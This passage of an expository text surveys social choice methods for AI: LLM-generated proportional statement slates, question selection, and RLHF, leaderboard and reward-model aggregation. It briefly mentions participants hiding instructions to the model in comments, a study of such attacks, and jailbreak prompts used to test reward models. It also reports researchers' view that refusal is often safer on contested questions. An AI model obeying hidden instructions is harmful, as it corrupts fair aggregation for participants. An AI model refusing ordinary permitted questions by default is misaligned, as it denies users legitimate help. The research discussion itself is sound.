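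In the earlier example with nine agents and three seats, the committee of a, d and e satisfies plain justified representation but not BJR. Item a can represent only three of the six agents who approve a, b and c, and the other three could all demand b.

BJR also differs from extended justified representation (EJR), which lets an agent benefit from several items at once. Fish and colleagues illustrate this with two agents and two seats:

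| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If utilities are additive, c and d together give each agent a utility of 4, while a and b together give each agent only 3, so EJR rules out a and b. BJR instead requires a and b, because each agent then has one statement that expresses its view precisely. BJR's choice seems right for opinions, since two vague statements together don't express a view as well as one precise statement.

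To see why the procedure guarantees BJR, suppose that every member of a group of n/k agents values some statement at θ or more. The whole group is still present at the start of the first round that removes any of them, so the generative query could return their statement in that round. The statement it does return must therefore be worth at least θ to n/k of the remaining agents. The procedure removes the n/k agents who value that statement most, so the removed member of the group values it at θ or more, and the group has no justified complaint.

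### Where the hard search goes

With a list of 1,000 statements and every agent's utility for each, a generative query would be easy to answer by sorting the remaining agents' utilities for each statement and comparing the 20th-highest values. All five rounds would involve at most 300,000 utilities. When any text is allowed, the same query requires finding the best of up to 10³⁰⁰ statements for a subgroup. The procedure takes polynomial time only if each such search is counted as a single step, as it is in the theorem.

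Prompt length also limits queries, because a prompt must include information about every agent in the group. Suppose a query can include at most 16 of the 100 agents. Everyone approves one popular statement, but for every set of 16 agents there is also a statement that only they approve. Every query can return one of these narrow statements. A slate of five of them covers at most 80 agents, leaving at least 20 without a statement they approve, even though the popular statement would have covered everyone. Even if a query can include an eighth of all agents, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with n/k.

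Fish and colleagues consider such an abundance of narrow statements implausible in practice. They prove that if opinions have limited complexity, each query needs only a random sample of agents, and the sample size doesn't depend on the size of the population. They measure complexity by the *VC dimension*, a concept from learning theory, which is 4 if opinions vary along three scales. But the sample size in the theorem grows with k⁴. For five statements it runs into the thousands, even before multiplying by an unspecified constant, so the theorem is useful for a national consultation but not for a small survey.

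### What Americans wanted from chatbots

Fish and colleagues tested the procedure on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to their users. On 1 and 2 November 2023, they surveyed 100 US residents through the recruitment platform Prolific, balancing the sample by age, gender and race. Participants read some background, considered three scenarios and answered four questions in their own words. They also rated how well each of six example statements captured their full opinion, from "not at all" (0) to "perfectly" (4).

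For discriminative queries, the prompt gave GPT-4 a participant's answers and example ratings, followed by the new statement. The prediction was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. To test this, Fish and colleagues hid one of the six ratings at a time and predicted it from the rest, for 600 predictions in all. Most were within one step of the true rating, though the predictions tended towards the middle of the scale. This tendency does no harm if it affects all participants alike, because the procedure depends only on the order of the utilities.

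Generative queries worked less well. With a single prompt, the results depended on its wording and on the order of the participants. The value of r had little effect on the output, and for large groups the model wrote bland statements meant to please everyone. The researchers therefore collected candidate statements from several prompts, each covering all the remaining participants, five chosen at random, or one participant and those with similar views. They then used discriminative queries to pick the best one.

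In 50 trials with 40 participants each, statements written for like-minded participants always had a 20th-highest predicted rating above 2.7. But they were the best of the four types of candidate in only about a third of the trials, so having several types helped. The trials compared candidates only with one another, so they didn't measure how far the best one was from the best possible statement.

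The final slate had five statements, each naming the most important rule for a chatbot that adapts to its users:

1. Give users control over how much it adapts and what data it gets.
2. Let users choose whether it remembers their data.
3. Put privacy and data security first.
4. Avoid false or misleading information.
5. Emphasize privacy and require consent for data collection.

Four of the five statements concern privacy or user control, which surprised the researchers. But 72 of the 100 participants had raised at least one of these topics in their own words, so a proportional slate should include several statements on them. Plain justified representation might have allowed one statement on privacy and four on rarer concerns.

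A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the five statements. Fish and colleagues assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that maximized the total rating. Of the 100, 75 said that their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". Nobody rated another statement higher than the one they were assigned.

These ratings are the strongest evidence for the method because they come from people. But the study didn't compare the slate with any other, so it is unclear how much of the 93 percent is due to the procedure. GPT-4 wrote one of the example statements without seeing any participant's answers. It said that chatbots should always offer an opt-out, and 49 of 100 people in the first sample said that it captured their opinion "perfectly". The two samples aren't directly comparable, because people in the first had thought about the topic for longer. Few people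 object to privacy, so a question that divides the public would have been a harder test.

### Imperfect queries and a word limit

In a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements. With 100 agents and a 200-word limit, each agent's share is two words, so a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters.

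The algorithm starts at the highest level of utility and tries short statements before long ones. For each length, it uses a generative query to look for the statement that the most remaining agents would rate at that level or higher. If the supporters' combined shares of the word budget cover the statement's length, the algorithm adds the statement to the slate and removes just enough supporters to cover that length. When no length works, the algorithm moves down a level.

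Boehmer and colleagues also allow for four kinds of error:

- Predicted utilities may be off by up to β.
- The statement that the model writes may have only a share γ of the greatest possible number of supporters.
- Those supporters may value it up to δ less than requested.
- The search may cover only statements up to a share μ of the permitted length, because GPT-4o often stays well below a word limit.

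The slate then satisfies a weaker form of BJR. A group needs 1/(γμ) times as many members to have a guarantee, and its members may all get up to 2β + δ less utility than they could have had. Suppose γ and μ are both 0.8, β and δ are both 1, and utilities run from 1 to 6. Twenty agents who would all give a rating of 6 to the same 40-word statement now have no guarantee. With 32 such agents, at least one is guaranteed a statement that it rates 3 or higher. No algorithm can avoid the loss of 2β + δ in the worst case, and the factor 1/(γμ) is close to the best possible for slates with many statements.

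The slates were much fairer than this worst case in simulations where the researchers computed perfect answers and then added random errors. But the simulated agents had positions on only five issues, and real opinion is far more complex.

The practical version, PROSE, uses GPT-4o and needs only some text from each person. Boehmer and colleagues ran it on three sets of 80 drug reviews, with a 160-word limit for each set, and on comments by 41 people in a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a 164-word limit. The table shows the average utility of people's assigned statements on a scale from 1 to 6. The first two columns are for reviews of a birth control drug. All ratings are equally common in the first column's reviews, while the second column's reviews have only extreme and middling ratings.

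| Method | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, selected ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | **3.42** | **3.87** | **3.39** | **3.54** |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| One statement for each cluster of similar texts | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with everyone's texts | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

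PROSE had the highest average in all four cases, although its lead over two of the other methods for the obesity drug could be due to chance. It also beat the five-statement version, whose slates were two to three times longer. That version gave some people statements they rated very low, because five statements didn't cover all the opinions.

GPT-4o, rather than people, estimated the utilities for these slates, using a separate prompt and step-by-step reasoning. Its estimates correlated only weakly with PROSE's own predictions. This makes the evaluation more independent, but also means that at least one of the two prompts predicts people's opinions badly. PROSE's lead is therefore weaker evidence than the ratings from the fresh sample in 2023.

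### Can a prediction stand in for a vote?

The people whose answers shaped the chatbot slate never saw it or voted on it. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) object to treating such an output as what the people want. They argue that a collective will doesn't exist independently of the procedure used to find it, and that people's preferences depend on the setting in which they express them. They think statements from a language model can help a public understand itself but shouldn't settle binding decisions.

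Boehmer and colleagues largely agree, since they intend their work at most to inform decisions. Fish and colleagues point out that a fresh sample of people rated the slate without the model's involvement. They also suggest replacing each generative query with a round in which participants and models propose statements and people vote on them. This would answer most of the objection but lose much of the speed that makes the method attractive for large populations.

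Errors in the predictions could also harm some groups more than others. If the model overestimates how much a minority likes the majority's statement, the procedure removes the minority's members early, as if they were satisfied, and never searches for a statement that represents them. They would then have a justified complaint that can't be detected from the predicted utilities.

There is some evidence that language models represent some people's views less accurately than others'. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used models from around 2023 to predict Brazilians' choices between policies. The predictions beat a rule that assumed people always side with their preferred candidate, but were more accurate for liberals and people with more education. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions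 and tested 18 models that summarized them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. When general-purpose models rated summaries from the viewpoint of individual people, the correlation with those people's own ratings never exceeded 0.4. A small model trained on human ratings did better, so it may be worth training one for discriminative queries too.

Fish and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and call for tests before anyone uses the method for high-stakes decisions. They used a version of GPT-4 that had not been tuned on human feedback, partly because earlier research had found that such tuning skews models towards the opinions of certain groups. Both teams also warn that a participant could hide instructions to the model in a comment. Gudiño-Rosero studied such attacks on consensus statements written by language models and found that their success depended on how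 opinions were distributed and on the rhetoric of the attack.

The BJR guarantee also depends on how accurately the queries are answered. Fish and colleagues chose this design so that the proof remains valid as models improve. Boehmer and colleagues add that their guarantee weakens gradually as errors grow, and that the algorithm can run without the size of the errors as an input. But an organizer needs this information to say what a particular slate guarantees, and nobody can measure γ for real opinions, because that would require knowing the best possible statement.

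Some newer methods require less of the model. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) look for a single statement. Their algorithm only samples possible statements and voters, so the model doesn't have to produce the best statement for a group. With high probability, the algorithm finds a statement that approximately respects every group's right to veto a share of the alternatives proportional to the group's size. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee this with substantially fewer queries. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds fairness into the writing process by treating the choice of each word or word fragment as a collective decision.

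### Choosing from what participants wrote

An organizer can avoid the open-ended search by choosing only from texts that participants wrote. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) studies deliberative polls, in which participants propose questions for a panel of experts who have time for only a few. As under CC, each participant's utility for a slate depends only on the question they value most on it. Their utility for a question is its similarity to the one they proposed, measured by comparing a language model's numerical representations of the two texts.

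De and colleagues score a slate by the size of the largest group whose members would all be better off with some participant's question that is not on the slate. More precisely, that question must give every member utility above some common threshold, while no question on the slate gives any member utility above it. They divide the group's size by n/k, so a slate with a score below 1 satisfies justified representation. With 57 agents and eight questions, a group needs at least eight members to be entitled to representation. In one session, the largest such group had six members under the moderator's slate and three under the best slate of participants' questions.

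Checking a given slate is fast. For each alternative question, an algorithm sorts the agents by utility and finds the largest dissatisfied group in a single pass, which takes about mn log n steps in total. Finding the slate with the lowest score is NP-hard, so De and colleagues use an integer program. The variable x_c is 1 if question c is on the slate, and y_{i,s} is 1 if agent i has a question worth at least s to it:

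- minimize J, the size of the largest dissatisfied group
- the x_c add up to k
- y_{i,s} is at most the sum of x_c over the questions that agent i values at s or more
- for each question and each level s, at most J of the agents who value the question at s or more have y_{i,s} = 0

Only J and the x_c have to be whole numbers. If the solver returns a fraction for some y, one can raise it to 1 without breaking any condition.

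De and colleagues applied this to 12 past sessions on democratic reform and AI. They compared the moderators' choices with random slates, the integer program's slates and 100 slates of new questions that GPT-4o wrote for each session. The table shows average scores, where lower is better:

| Slate | Eight sessions with 48–65 questions | Four sessions with 164–293 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.26 | 1.23 |
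| Moderator | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| GPT-4o, average slate | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 | **0.40** | 0.52 |
| Integer program | 0.42 | **0.26** |

The moderators' slates failed justified representation in half of the sessions. GPT-4o's best slate scored better than the integer program's in three sessions, equally well in three and worse in six, including all four larger sessions. The integer program has an advantage in this comparison because it minimizes the score directly, whereas GPT-4o was only asked for questions that summarize the others. However, De and colleagues note that the program may be too slow for large sessions if the moderator needs the slate during the event.

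The score considers only complaints based on questions that participants proposed, so the audit would miss a question that a large group might prefer but nobody wrote. BJR covers such complaints, but only if the generative query finds the best text. Both approaches predict utilities, and De and colleagues didn't check their predictions with the participants. They found that the similarity measure was good at recognizing duplicate questions in a public dataset, but two people can ask similar questions and want different answers.

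De and colleagues suggest that future work could select from a pool of questions written by participants and by a language model. The model would only propose questions, and an exact solver would choose from the pool. It would matter less if the model failed to find the best possible text, because the solver could always select the participants' own questions.

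## AI models ranked and trained for people who disagree

A consultation can end with five statements, but a company that trains a chatbot usually wants one model for everyone. Developers commonly fit the model to people's judgements using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score each response, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring ones.

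The scores usually follow the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of responses a and b, the probability that an annotator prefers a is

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

a wins half the time when the scores are equal and 73 percent of the time when it leads by one point. The formula does not account for who the annotator is, so it treats disagreement between people as random noise.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

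When people really disagree, fitting these scores amounts to holding a vote. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the scores rank responses by Borda count, which here is the share of annotators who prefer a response to another, averaged over the alternatives. If every annotator has a complete ranking, this gives the same order as adding up Borda utilities. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any pair of responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

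Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain the reason in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the real win rates put the responses in the same order.

The aggregation step is therefore easy to compute. As with Approval Voting, one adds up each response's points, and the response with the highest total wins the only seat. The small amount of information in each comparison limits the result.

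Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students with college applications. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose the information lowers utility by one point each for 80 percent of users and raises it by 50 points each for the other 20 percent. Mentioning the grant would then raise average utility by 9.2 points, but four out of five annotators vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. They also point out that ignoring the intensity of preferences has an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

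Objectives can also conflict. In a public dataset, half of the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them on *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 percent of the prompts, compared with 4 percent for a model trained only on harmlessness. They then trained a model that gives each response a range of possible scores. Judging responses by the bottom of that range lowered the 25 percent to 13 percent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

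### Repairing the single score

Borda count is also sensitive to *clones*, near-copies of a response. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer a to b, 60 percent prefer a to c, and 75 percent prefer b to c. Then a wins, because its average against the other two responses is 60 percent and b's is 57.5 percent. If the list also contains a paraphrase of c, b's average rises to 63.3 percent and b wins, although no annotator's preferences have changed. This matters in practice because language models produce many paraphrases. One remedy in the survey gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. If c and its paraphrase count half each, a wins again, but the developer has to decide how to measure closeness.

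Real reward models have a further problem because they use the same parameters to score every response. If every annotator prefers one response to another, Borda count always ranks the preferred response higher, but according to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank it lower.

*Nash learning from human feedback* looks, without using scores, for a mixture of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mixture. A linear program finds this mixture when the list of responses is short. Exact clones don't affect this method, but near-clones can.

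The survey also compares how much average utility RLHF and Nash learning can lose when each annotator makes one comparison. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and η measures how reliably annotators pick the response they prefer. For large η, the best response can have at least about η times the average utility of the one RLHF chooses, and the proved upper limit on this factor grows with η². Under Nash learning the factor is at most about η/2, and no method using the same data can guarantee a smaller one. The possible loss grows with η because when people almost always pick the response they prefer, their choices carry less information about how strongly they prefer it.

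However, Nash learning does not help a large minority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if 51 percent prefer one response and 49 percent the other, both methods always give the first.

### A leaderboard's top three

Users of LMArena, a website that ranks language models, enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and pick one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to these choices. Users can try the top few models and keep the one they like best, so a leaderboard doesn't have to produce a single winner. The top k models then form a committee that each user judges only by their favourite member, as under CC.

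Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, construct two populations that the leaderboard can't tell apart. Each has six models to choose from:

| Population | Rankings, best model first |
|---|---|
| Divided | 60%: abcdef; 40%: fedcba |
| Varied | 10% each: abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

In both populations, 60 percent of users prefer the alphabetically earlier model in any pair, so the leaderboard ranks the models from a to f. The top three include each user's favourite in the varied population, but in the divided one they are the three models that 40 percent of users like least.

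Under CC, the best three for the varied population are a, b and c. For the divided population, a best set must include both a and f. No set is best for both, so a method that uses only pairwise totals must fail to choose a best set for at least one of them.

Haghtalab and colleagues look for a set that no large group would want to change, rather than the best set. A set of k models is *locally stable* if, for every model outside it, at most a share 1/k of users prefer that model to all k. In the divided population, 40 percent prefer f to all of a, b and c, which is more than a third, so the top three are unstable. The set a, b, f is stable for both populations. It leaves out c, but in the varied population only 20 percent of users prefer c to all three. Pairwise totals can therefore be enough to find a stable set even when they are not enough to identify the best one.

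Haghtalab and colleagues measure how far a set is from stability by multiplying the largest dissatisfied share by k. A set is stable if this ratio is at most 1, and the unstable top three have a ratio of 1.2. A committee with a high CC score can still have a high ratio. In the earlier example, a third of the agents prefer a missing item to all 99 members of the best CC committee, so the ratio is 33. In the other direction, Munagala and colleagues show that a ratio close to 1 guarantees an average rank close to that of a random committee or better.

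### Filling the places in rounds

To find a nearly stable set, Haghtalab and colleagues adapt a method called *iterated rounding*. The original version needs every user's complete ranking. Leaving out small estimation errors, it works as follows:

1. Find a lottery over sets of k/2 models such that, whichever model one picks, a random user prefers it to everything in a randomly drawn set with probability at most 2/k.
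2. Choose one set from the lottery. A user is satisfied if this set is at least as good for them as a random draw would be, with probability at least 1/4. Some set in the lottery leaves at most a quarter of the users unsatisfied.
3. Repeat the process for the unsatisfied users with half as many places, and continue until all k places are full.

A satisfied user from the first round who prefers some outside model to the chosen set must also prefer it to at least a quarter of the draws. The lottery ensures that the share of users who prefer the outside model to a draw averages at most 2/k, so at most 8/k of users are in this position. The second round has half as many places, which doubles the limit, but it concerns only a quarter of the users, so it adds 4/k. Later rounds add 2/k, 1/k and so on, for a total of 16/k. The ratio is therefore at most about 16.

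This guarantee is useless for short lists. With ten places, for example, 16/k is more than 100 percent. With 100 places, at most 16 percent of users prefer any one missing model to every model in the set. A leaderboard must also be stable at every cut-off, so Haghtalab and colleagues compute sets of size 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and list them one after another. This raises the bound to 64/k.

Their version estimates satisfaction by asking each user to find their favourite in the chosen set and compare it with their favourites in several random draws. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k and only logarithmically with the number of models, but it also grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted estimation error. At ε = 0.05, this factor alone is 400, and the proved ratio rises from 16 to 39. For a board of 20 models, asking each user for a complete ranking would be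 simpler and takes fewer than 70 comparisons.

That is still a lot to ask of someone who has to read two responses each time, and it is the main obstacle to using the method. Computation is a smaller concern at this scale, since there are only 15,504 ways to choose five models from 20. The method needs to choose each user's next pair based on earlier answers. It also assumes that users are consistent, although someone may prefer one model for code and another for poetry.

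Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run the method on votes that LMArena had already collected, because it chooses its own questions, so they used the votes to build a simulated population. For each of the 20 largest categories of prompt, they ranked the top 20 models from the real votes and generated users whose rankings were noisy copies of that ranking. With low noise, the Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable for the top four and top five. With moderate noise, it was unstable only for the top five, and with high noise there were no violations. The new rankings were stable at every cut-off and noise level, which is far better than the proved bound. A simpler variant that adds one model per round did slightly better, but it has no comparable guarantee.

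The simulation suggests that unstable leaderboards are possible with realistic differences between kinds of prompt. It doesn't show how many real users the current top five leaves out, because it assumes people differ mainly in what they ask about.

### A few reward models instead of one

A developer can also train several models, each for a different reward function. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of weighted reward functions that reproduces the level of disagreement among annotators. If 70 percent of annotators prefer one response to another, reward functions with a total weight of 70 percent should score it higher. They call this *pairwise calibration* and minimize the average squared difference between the share of annotators and the total weight.

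Perfect calibration is always possible with enough reward functions, but finding them is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when the developer knows the share for every pair. A fast algorithm for finding them could also test whether any population of rankings could produce a given table of shares. Repeating that test would solve *Minimum Feedback Arc Set*, the NP-hard problem of removing as few arrows as possible from a network so that no cycle remains.

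Near-perfect calibration requires only a few reward functions. If one could copy the reward functions of 25 random annotators and weight them equally, the expected squared error for any pair would be at most 0.01, regardless of population size. In general, the number of functions needed for an average error of ε grows like 1/ε. The proof doesn't provide a way to find these functions, since nobody can observe an annotator's complete reward function.

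In practice, Halpern and colleagues train one reward model after another, each on the error left by the earlier ones, and then adjust the weights. They tested this on four datasets with several judgements per comparison. Sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single model that predicts the same winner for everyone, and the improvement tapered off at around six models. Such a single model is easy to beat on divided questions, since its squared error is at least 0.09 when people split 70–30. A Bradley–Terry model could predict the split by giving the two responses close scores, but a chatbot trained to maximize those scores would still favour the majority's response.

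The method can't recover who likes what, because it too uses only pairwise shares. Two reward functions, one ranking the six models from a to f with weight 0.6 and the other from f to a with weight 0.4, perfectly match both the divided population and the varied one, in which every user ranks f fourth. For the varied population, a developer who trusted this pair would build a second product around f, which is nobody's favourite. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest asking people to rank several responses or pick the best of several. The questions people are asked therefore limit the method more than the NP-hardness of finding a perfect fit does.

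A few questions can be enough if people's tastes have a simple structure. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes each person's reward function as a weighted mixture of a few shared components, and cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights. Estimating the weights requires recording which answers come from the same person.

### Proportional shares within one model

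Kim and colleagues keep one model but make it choose its responses at random, giving each response a probability proportional to the number of people who like it best. They can't calculate these numbers from the share of people who prefer one response to another, but they can bound them. If only 40 percent of people prefer a response to some alternative, it is the favourite of at most 40 percent, because everyone whose favourite it is prefers it to every alternative.

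Their basic rule calculates this upper bound for each response and sets the response's probability in proportion to it. With two responses and a 51–49 split, the bounds are exact, and the model gives one response 51 percent of the time and the other 49 percent. In the example with six models, the bound is 60 percent for a and 40 percent for each of the others. The six bounds add up to 260 percent, so the rule picks a 23 percent of the time and each of the others 15 percent. In the divided population, a and f then each get 38 percent of their proportional share, and most of the remaining probability goes to models that are nobody's favourite.

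The computation is trivial, since it takes one minimum per response, so the limit is again information. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, where M is the number of responses. They also prove that the objective itself conflicts with majority rule, because a method can't always guarantee each group part of its share and also always choose a response that beats every other by majority.

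They therefore add a setting that moves the model gradually from proportionality towards the majority's choice. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional version beat a randomly chosen film in 60 percent of comparisons and gave every group at least 49 percent of its share. RLHF and Nash learning won about 78 and 77 percent, but at least one group got nothing. For a small language model that answered questions about favourite colours, the proportional version won 62 percent of comparisons against the original model and gave every group at least 9 percent of its share. A standard method won 86 percent, but again at least one group got nothing. The differences were smaller on more ordinary prompts, with GPT-4.1 used in place of the annotators.

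### Voting over whole policies

A developer who knew everyone's complete reward function would face no limits on information, but computation would become difficult. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies this case, in which agents share an environment but have different rewards. They need one policy that fixes the probability of each action in each state.

There are infinitely many policies, so agents can't rank them in a list. But one can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The descriptions of all policies fill a *polytope*, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and an agent's average reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies. A policy's rank for an agent is the share of the polytope's volume made up of policies the agent likes no better than that one. Doubling an agent's rewards doesn't change this rank, so the method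 doesn't require comparing utilities between agents.

| Objective | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Highest rank for the worst-off agent | polynomial, apart from estimating volumes |
| Most agents who rank the policy above 7/8 of all policies, or above any fixed higher share | NP-hard |
| Most agents for whom the policy is optimal | hard to approximate |
| Highest sum of ranks (Borda) | unknown |

For the third objective, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even about 1/√n of the best possible number of agents, unless P equals NP. With n = 10,000 agents, that is about 1 percent of the best possible number.

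The worst-off agent, by contrast, is easy to protect to some extent. Any flat cut through a polytope's centre of mass leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37 percent, on each side. The policy at the centre of the policy polytope is therefore at least as good for every agent as about 37 percent of all policies, however much the agents' rewards conflict. Choosing this policy doesn't use the agents' preferences, so Alamdari and colleagues use linear programs to search for one that ranks higher for the worst-off agent.

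Borda count here requires maximizing the sum of the agents' ranks over a polytope of policies, rather than adding up points for each item on a list. An agent's rank rises slowly with reward at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and maximizing a sum of such curves over a polytope is NP-hard in general. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that the Borda problem is NP-hard too. Even if the exact optimum can't be computed efficiently, a policy that gives every agent a rank of at least q achieves at least a share q of the best Borda score.

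They tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Five agents each cared about a different warehouse. In the table, each agent's rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the agents' rewards.

| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.439 | 0.050 |
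| Highest reward for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Approval of the top 10% of policies | 0.079 | 0.529 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Highest rank for the worst-off | 0.019 | 0.536 |

The rules that use raw rewards did badly partly because the experiment put the agents' rewards on different, randomly chosen scales. That is a fair test if the rewards are inferred from people's behaviour, which doesn't reveal the scale. In a second experiment, where ten agents cared about random sets of warehouses, Borda had the highest Nash welfare and the rank-based worst-off rule had the lowest inequality.

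Integer programs were fast enough for the voting rules here, but the environment had only 243 states and six actions. A language model has a different state for every possible conversation, so nobody could estimate these volumes directly.

### One model or several

Researchers disagree about which of these objectives a developer should choose, and faster algorithms won't settle the disagreement. Freedman argues for making the vote explicit. In her system, a jury of personal reward models ranks a few candidate responses, and a voting rule picks one. People can inspect the rule and replace it, which they can't easily do when it is implicit in the training of a single reward model. Her main choice is instant-runoff voting, because it handles clones well. So far she has tested the system only with simulated annotators. The system still returns one response, so a permanent minority may lose every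 vote.

Offering several models avoids this when people can choose between them. In the divided population, a and f together give every user their favourite. A single model that mixed the two in proportion to their support would give a random user their favourite only 52 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if it always used a. Mixing makes more sense when people share the results, as with a long list of recommendations, or when a developer wants to keep responses varied.

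Offering several models can isolate people with others who think alike. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets small partly for this reason, and partly because each additional model needs another round of training. They also doubt that a system should reproduce disagreement on highly contested questions, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. Offering several models isn't possible for the warehouse inspector, because every agent has to live with the same visits.
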